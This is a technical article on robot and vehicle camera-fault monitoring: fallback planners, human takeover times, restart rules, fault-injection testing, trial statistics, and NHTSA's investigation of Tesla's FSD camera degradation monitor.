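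AESOP was compared with two other planners in 500 simulated scenarios, with the language model allowed 1.5 seconds to answer. A planner that looked for an escape only after the danger appeared reached the model's chosen landing area in 15 percent of cases. A planner that prepared fallbacks but did not account for the model's delay reached it in 23 percent, and AESOP reached it in 100 percent.

That result depends on the answer arriving in time. In tests on drone hardware, the fast check's embedding took 0.028 seconds, but GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 took 18.9. With either language model, a drone would need to keep its fallback options available for much longer than 1.5 seconds. AESOP also assumes that the drone can still determine its position and speed, which it may not be able to do if it relies on the failed camera.

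FORTRESS, presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does more of the slow work in advance. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for possible landing places, which takes 5.8 seconds per query. Other models list dangers to avoid, such as people or fire. After an alarm, the drone only has to plan a route to a stored location. Planning still took an average of 1.28 seconds on the drone's small computer. A drone flying at 2.5 meters per second covers 3.2 meters in that time, so it needs to hover or brake while it plans.

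Later systems also have a simple response for when they can't choose a better one. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses a vision-language model to choose a ship's fallback maneuver, but the ship holds its position if the model's answer is invalid or repeated queries produce no majority answer. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a self-driving system checks each recovery path before following it and brakes if none passes. The braking doesn't have to pass the same check, so it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

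### Handing over to a person

People need time to understand a situation before they can control a machine safely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed travels about 800 meters in 25.7 seconds. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found an average takeover time of just under 3 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or other device.

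Even the fastest driver in the simulator took more than 1.5 seconds, whereas braking in the gripper example starts after 150 milliseconds.

Unlike these drivers, who were sitting in the vehicle, a remote operator also has to deal with network delay, may be watching another robot, and has to work out where this one is and what it is holding. If the camera has failed, the operator may get the same black or frozen picture as the policy. The operator therefore needs a second view of the scene. The screen should show the age of every image, because a person can mistake a frozen picture for a live one.

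The robot should first reach a state it can maintain, then ask for help. An arm can stop and hold a stable load, a drone with enough battery can hover, and a car can move to the shoulder. If nobody answers within a set time, the robot needs a next step that doesn't depend on a person, such as landing the drone before its battery runs low. The robot should hand over control only when the operator actively accepts it, and its own speed and force limits should stay on afterwards.

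### Restarting after the image recovers

A sudden restart can be as dangerous as a late stop. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between people and robots in which unexpected activation accounted for more than 60 percent. Someone may reach in to clean the camera of a motionless arm, and the clearer image can end the alarm and let the arm restart while they are still within reach.

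For an arm that stopped because of a brief camera fault and touched nothing, a sensible restart rule is:

1. Wait until the image has passed every check for one second, with a new frame number each time.
2. Confirm with an independent sensor or a person that nobody is within reach.
3. Move the arm slowly by about 2 millimeters, and check that the wrist camera's image shifts as expected. In the earlier example, this is enough to reveal a frozen picture. The scene camera may need a larger movement.
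4. Discard the rest of the old action chunk and compute a new one from the current images, because objects may have moved during the stop.
5. Start at reduced speed, and return to normal speed only after several seconds without another alarm.

A person should inspect the robot before it restarts if it has hit or dropped something, if its camera has moved, or if nobody knows what caused the alarm. The robot also needs a manual restart after a power cut. According to Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, its robots need a reboot after a category 0 stop. After a protective stop from an external safeguard, the owner can let the robot restart automatically or require someone to press a button. Automatic restart is suitable only if the safeguard would detect a person anywhere within the arm's reach.

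The research systems differ in how readily they return to normal operation. The fallback-safe method never returns after a fault, which is simple and cautious, but every false alarm ends the task. *AutoAgent0* lets the car resume only when a normal plan passes its safety check.

Backtrack ignores new alarms for a set number of steps after each withdrawal so that the arm doesn't immediately withdraw again. A camera monitor shouldn't do this, because a second fault could begin during that time. Limiting the number of automatic restarts is safer, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends it because repeated attempts add contact, wear and delay. If the same camera fails three times in a shift, the arm should stay stopped until someone has checked the cable.

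## Testing the monitor before and during service

Before an arm goes into service, its builder should deliberately cause each camera fault and measure how far the arm travels before it stops. This method, called fault injection, tests the camera, monitor, threshold and brakes together at working speed. Most of the published detectors have only scored recorded or simulated runs and have not stopped a moving arm.

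### Injecting faults on a working arm

The easiest way to inject a fault is to run a small program between the camera driver and everything that uses the images. The program passes frames on unchanged until a chosen moment, then blackens, blurs, delays or repeats them. Both the monitor and the policy must get the altered frames. A freeze should be tested in two ways, once with repeated frames that keep the old frame number and timestamp and once with repeated frames that get new ones, because different checks catch the two cases.

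Software can't reproduce every effect of a real fault. For example, a hand casts a shadow before it touches the lens, lets light through between the fingers and makes a camera with automatic exposure lengthen its exposure time. Some tests should therefore use a real cloth, a greasy film, a bright lamp or an unplugged cable. A separate high-speed camera that films both the lens and the gripper can measure how long the gripper takes to stop after the lens is covered.

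| Setting | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Fault | All 11 in the earlier fault list |
| Strength | Just above the threshold, moderate, complete |
| Moment | Before the arm moves, at top speed, during the grasp, while carrying |
| Camera | Scene, wrist, both |

This gives 396 combinations. Ten one-minute runs of each take 66 hours. A freeze varies in duration rather than strength, and can last a tenth of a second, a second or until the end of the run.

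Tests should run the arm at the highest speed it will use in service, with its heaviest load. A test at 0.5 meters per second is weak evidence that the arm will stop safely at 1.5 meters per second, where the gripper in the earlier example needs more than five times the distance. The first runs should still be slow, with foam objects, nobody within reach and an independent stop circuit switched on.

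Each fault should start at a random moment, because the delay before braking depends on where the fault falls between two frames or two action chunks. Suppose the robot acts on alarms only at the end of a half-second chunk. If the test always starts the fault at the beginning of a chunk, braking begins about 0.5 seconds later, and the test misses the worst case of 0.65 seconds.

For every run, the builder should record when the fault starts, when the monitor raises the alarm, when braking starts and when the arm stops, all on the same clock. The builder should also record the distance the arm traveled and any contact, including its force and the object touched. If the alarm came too late for the arm to stop within its clearance, the run counts as a missed hazard. The longest distance matters more than the average. If the builder compares two monitors by average delay, that average should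 include a penalty for misses, as VLA-FAIL's measure does.

### How many trials support a claim

Suppose a monitor catches every fault in the test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, and the number of trials determines how far above. If the miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3/n

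This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If the monitor has no misses in 30 trials, its miss rate is below about 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. With no misses in 300 trials, the limit falls to about 1 percent. The earlier figure of 60,000 rollouts to show an injury chance below 0.005 percent comes from the same rule.

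A good monitor can fail this test by bad luck. If its true miss rate is 0.1 percent, ten times better than required, it still has about a one in four chance of missing at least one fault in 300. A longer test that allows a miss or two is fairer to it:

| Misses allowed | Trials needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Chance that a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 74% |
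| 1 | 474 | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 97% |

The builder has to choose the row before the test starts, because extending a 300-trial test after the first miss gives a bad monitor extra chances to pass.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the faults the robot will meet. Covering the same lens with the same black cloth 300 times in the same light shows only that the monitor can detect that cloth in that light. If a builder spreads 300 trials evenly over 11 faults, each fault gets about 27, which is only enough to show that its miss rate is below about 11 percent. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent for every fault takes 300 trials per fault, or 3,300 in all. If someone then changes the threshold, all the trials have to be run again.

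A computer can insert faults into recorded images from thousands of runs overnight and count how many the monitor misses. The recordings can't show what the arm would have done or touched, so the builder still needs to run the real arm to measure how far it moves and whether it touches anything.

Testing quickly becomes impractical as harms get rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers in the United States.

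### Counting false alarms over normal shifts

Measuring false alarms takes long runs of ordinary work, including sunrise, cleaning, shift changes and bare tables. During these runs, the monitor should record its alarms without stopping the arm, while a laser scanner or a fence protects people. Because the arm keeps moving, the builder can see whether it carried on safely after each alarm, in which case the alarm was false.

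The rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as to trials. If a monitor raises no false alarms in T hours, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95 percent confidence. For example, 24 hours without a false alarm show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about one per eight-hour shift.

The 3 rises to about 4.7 for one false alarm, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. If a monitor raises three false alarms in 80 hours, or 0.3 per shift, the true rate could be as high as 0.78 per shift. It could be higher still if the alarms come in groups, as they do when a wrist camera keeps returning to the same white wall.

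### Tesla's camera monitor and nine crashes

The largest case of a disputed camera monitor in field use is the previously mentioned investigation of Tesla by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives the car while a human driver supervises. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed its monitor, the "degradation detection system", when the company began to rely on cameras alone.

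| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to move from cameras and radar to cameras only |
| November 28, 2023 | A car using FSD is in a fatal crash |
| June 27, 2024 | Tesla reports that crash to NHTSA |
| June 28, 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to the monitor |
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four reported crashes |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles |
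| July 2, 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a request for information in 24 parts |

An engineering analysis is a required step before a recall, according to Reuters, as cited in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). By the time NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it had linked nine crashes to the problem, with one death and one injury, and planned to examine six more incidents.

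NHTSA reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. In other crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The monitor's alleged safety defect is still unproven. NHTSA says the data "raise concerns" that both the original and updated monitors fail to detect glare and airborne dust or to warn the driver properly, and it opened the engineering analysis to find out whether they do. In March, it didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

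In its own analysis, Tesla found that the update, had it been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. With only nine cases, the true share of similar crashes that the update might affect could be from about 7 to 70 percent.

The nine crashes can't show how often the monitor misses poor visibility, because the list leaves out every drive on which the monitor warned the driver in time, or missed the problem but nothing happened. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would at least let it calculate a crash rate.

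An alert immediately before impact is almost useless at highway speed. Suppose a car is traveling at 70 miles per hour toward a stopped vehicle, and the driver takes 3 seconds to respond, about the average in the studies of takeover time. If the car then brakes at 7 meters per second squared, it travels 164 meters between the alert and stopping. The alert therefore has to come at least 5.2 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at its original speed. If the alert comes 100 meters from the vehicle, the car can stop in time only from about 49 miles per hour or less.

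### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued to the outlet's editor that cameras alone are safer than cameras with ordinary radar because radar adds more noise than useful information. Musk conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone but said that no such radar existed, and the editor replied that it did.

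An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" is now part of the investigation. NHTSA says it appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. The document is not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it contains evidence that radar catches situations that cameras miss.

Tesla also says it has largely dealt with glare. In the document that closed the first stage of the investigation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA reports that Tesla claimed a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" on an April 2025 earnings call, and that Tesla said this eliminates the harm glare does to its cameras.

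The term appears to mean that the network uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could help, because ordinary processing can remove detail that the raw readings contain. But it can't recover detail where a pixel has reached its maximum or where fog or dust has blocked the light. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of the feature and for an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

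Much of Tesla's defense is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later response, so no public version exists. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence behind the figure of three crashes in nine.

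### Fewer false brakings and their possible cost

NHTSA has also investigated Tesla for the opposite error, "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply for no visible reason. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes that four-year investigation, which covered 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within 1 to 3 seconds, often on sunny highways with shadows on the road.

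NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents and no crashes. Some of Tesla's data on the problem came from after the move to cameras only. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking, and NHTSA recorded only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before it closed the case in June. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but noted that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

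The 25,900 harmless brakings and the nine crashes are not directly comparable because the two investigations cover different cars, periods and parts of the software. The public records also do not show how many of the nine crashes a more sensitive setting would have prevented, or how many extra brakings it would have caused.

NHTSA's July request to Tesla could help answer this. It covers every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing related to poor visibility. For each one, Tesla must say whether it changed a threshold, added data or improved labels, and report any effect on missed detections. NHTSA hasn't said that less false braking led to more missed hazards.

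### The information request as a checklist

A robot builder can use the July request as a list of what a regulator may want to know after an accident. Most of this information is far easier to record during testing than to reconstruct later.

| What NHTSA asks Tesla for | What to record for a robot arm |
|---|---|
| Time from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognizing it | Detection delay for each injected fault |
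| Time from detection to an alert | Time until the operator gets the alarm |
| Time from recognition to the decision to disengage or continue, and from an alert to disengagement | Time until the drives get the stop command, and until the arm stands still |
| Any slowing, braking or steering at or before disengagement | The arm's path and speed after the fault |
| Poor-visibility conditions that the system can't recognize | Faults and strengths that the monitor missed |
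| True and false positives and negatives, thresholds, and reasons for changes | The same information for every software version |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data | Number of runs with each fault in each set |
| Whether the driver can dismiss an alert | Who silenced an alarm, when and why |

NHTSA asks for the counts separately for two updates to Tesla's monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks whether Tesla changed their thresholds because of photon counting. A new camera or new image processing can shift a monitor's scores even if the monitor is unchanged, so a builder should repeat the fault tests after either change.

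Tesla often measures performance in "regressions" in its documents, and NHTSA asks how Tesla defines the term and whether that definition has changed. If a robot company changes its definition of a false alarm between versions, a falling count may not mean fewer needless stops. NHTSA also asks for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each relevant change, so a company has good reason to write down the expected effect before releasing an update.

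A warning's design matters as much as its timing. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested how they affected drivers' ability to recognize when they need to take over and respond. A quieter alert annoys people less when it is false, but a driver looking out of the window can miss a silent yellow message. It has not been publicly established whether the changes contributed to the nine crashes.

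NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began. Without that window, a crash could go uncounted because the system handed control to the driver a second before impact. A robot should likewise log any contact shortly after a stop or handover as part of the same event.

### Since the August deadline

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for answering eight of the 24 requests from August 12 to September 23, 2026. Those eight requests cover, among other things, the details of each crash, the "Radar Saves Us" material, photon counting and the changes made to reduce false braking. The timing figures, the positive and negative counts and the reasons for the quieter alert were still due on August 12.

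As of early December 2026, there was no news of a recall or of a decision to close the case, and it was unclear whether Tesla had answered every request.

The news report *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) covers two more crashes, in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether poor camera input contributed to the stops. Another news report, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), identifies three more in federal records, which also contain redactions. A report that a system was engaged doesn't show that it caused the crash, and these cases don't belong with the nine unless NHTSA adds them.

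### Finding missed faults in service

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. Tesla says in a public statement quoted by NHTSA that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, but even that much driving is little help in finding missed hazards if the records lack consistent labels.

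Late reports cause a similar problem. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 seven months after it happened. NHTSA later opened a separate inquiry (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) into numerous Tesla reports that came several months or more after the crashes. Any count of crashes from recent months would therefore have been too low.

A robot company can automatically save the same data for every alarm, contact and operator intervention. The record should cover at least the 15 seconds before the event and include the images, frame times, monitor scores, joint readings, commands, threshold and software version. Reviewers should label the camera fault separately from the outcome, because a black image that the monitor fails to flag is a missed fault even if the robot's next grasp succeeds.

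The company should also review random periods without an alarm, because reviewing only alarms never reveals a fault that raised no alarm and caused no trouble. If 300 random one-minute clips from these periods contain no missed fault, then with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 1 percent of minutes without an alarm contain one. That could still be nearly five minutes in an eight-hour shift. The company should review contacts and operator interventions separately, since missed faults are probably more common there.

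The robot can also test its monitor at the start of each shift. While the arm stands still, software can feed the monitor a black image and then a repeated one for each camera, and confirm that the stop command reaches the drives. The arm shouldn't start work if either alarm fails. The test takes seconds and catches a monitor that someone has disconnected or an update has broken, but it doesn't show whether the monitor can detect faint faults.

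When the company changes a threshold, it should run the old and new settings on the same stored faults and normal shifts. It can then see how many more faults the monitor misses, if any, in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### From a supervised car to a robot arm

The same methods for timing alerts, counting errors and recording changes work for both the car and the arm, but the acceptable values differ. A car at 70 miles per hour moves about 63 times as fast as the gripper in the example. The car needs an alert seconds ahead, and needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. The gripper can stop in 12.5 centimeters, usually without danger, so its monitor can use a lower threshold.

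The other main difference is that FSD requires someone in the seat who is watching the road, and Tesla's monitor relies on that person to act on its warning. Even in a car, this is a weak safeguard. When NHTSA investigated Autopilot, another Tesla driver-assistance system, it identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that the system's controls and warnings were insufficient in certain circumstances, and that Tesla had agreed in its defect report.

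Usually nobody is at a robot arm's controls to respond to an alert, so the test should measure the time until the arm stops moving, not the time until the monitor raises the alert.

The Tesla case also covers only poor visibility, not frozen frames, which did the most harm in the simulated arm tests. An arm builder has to get evidence about frozen frames from fault injection.
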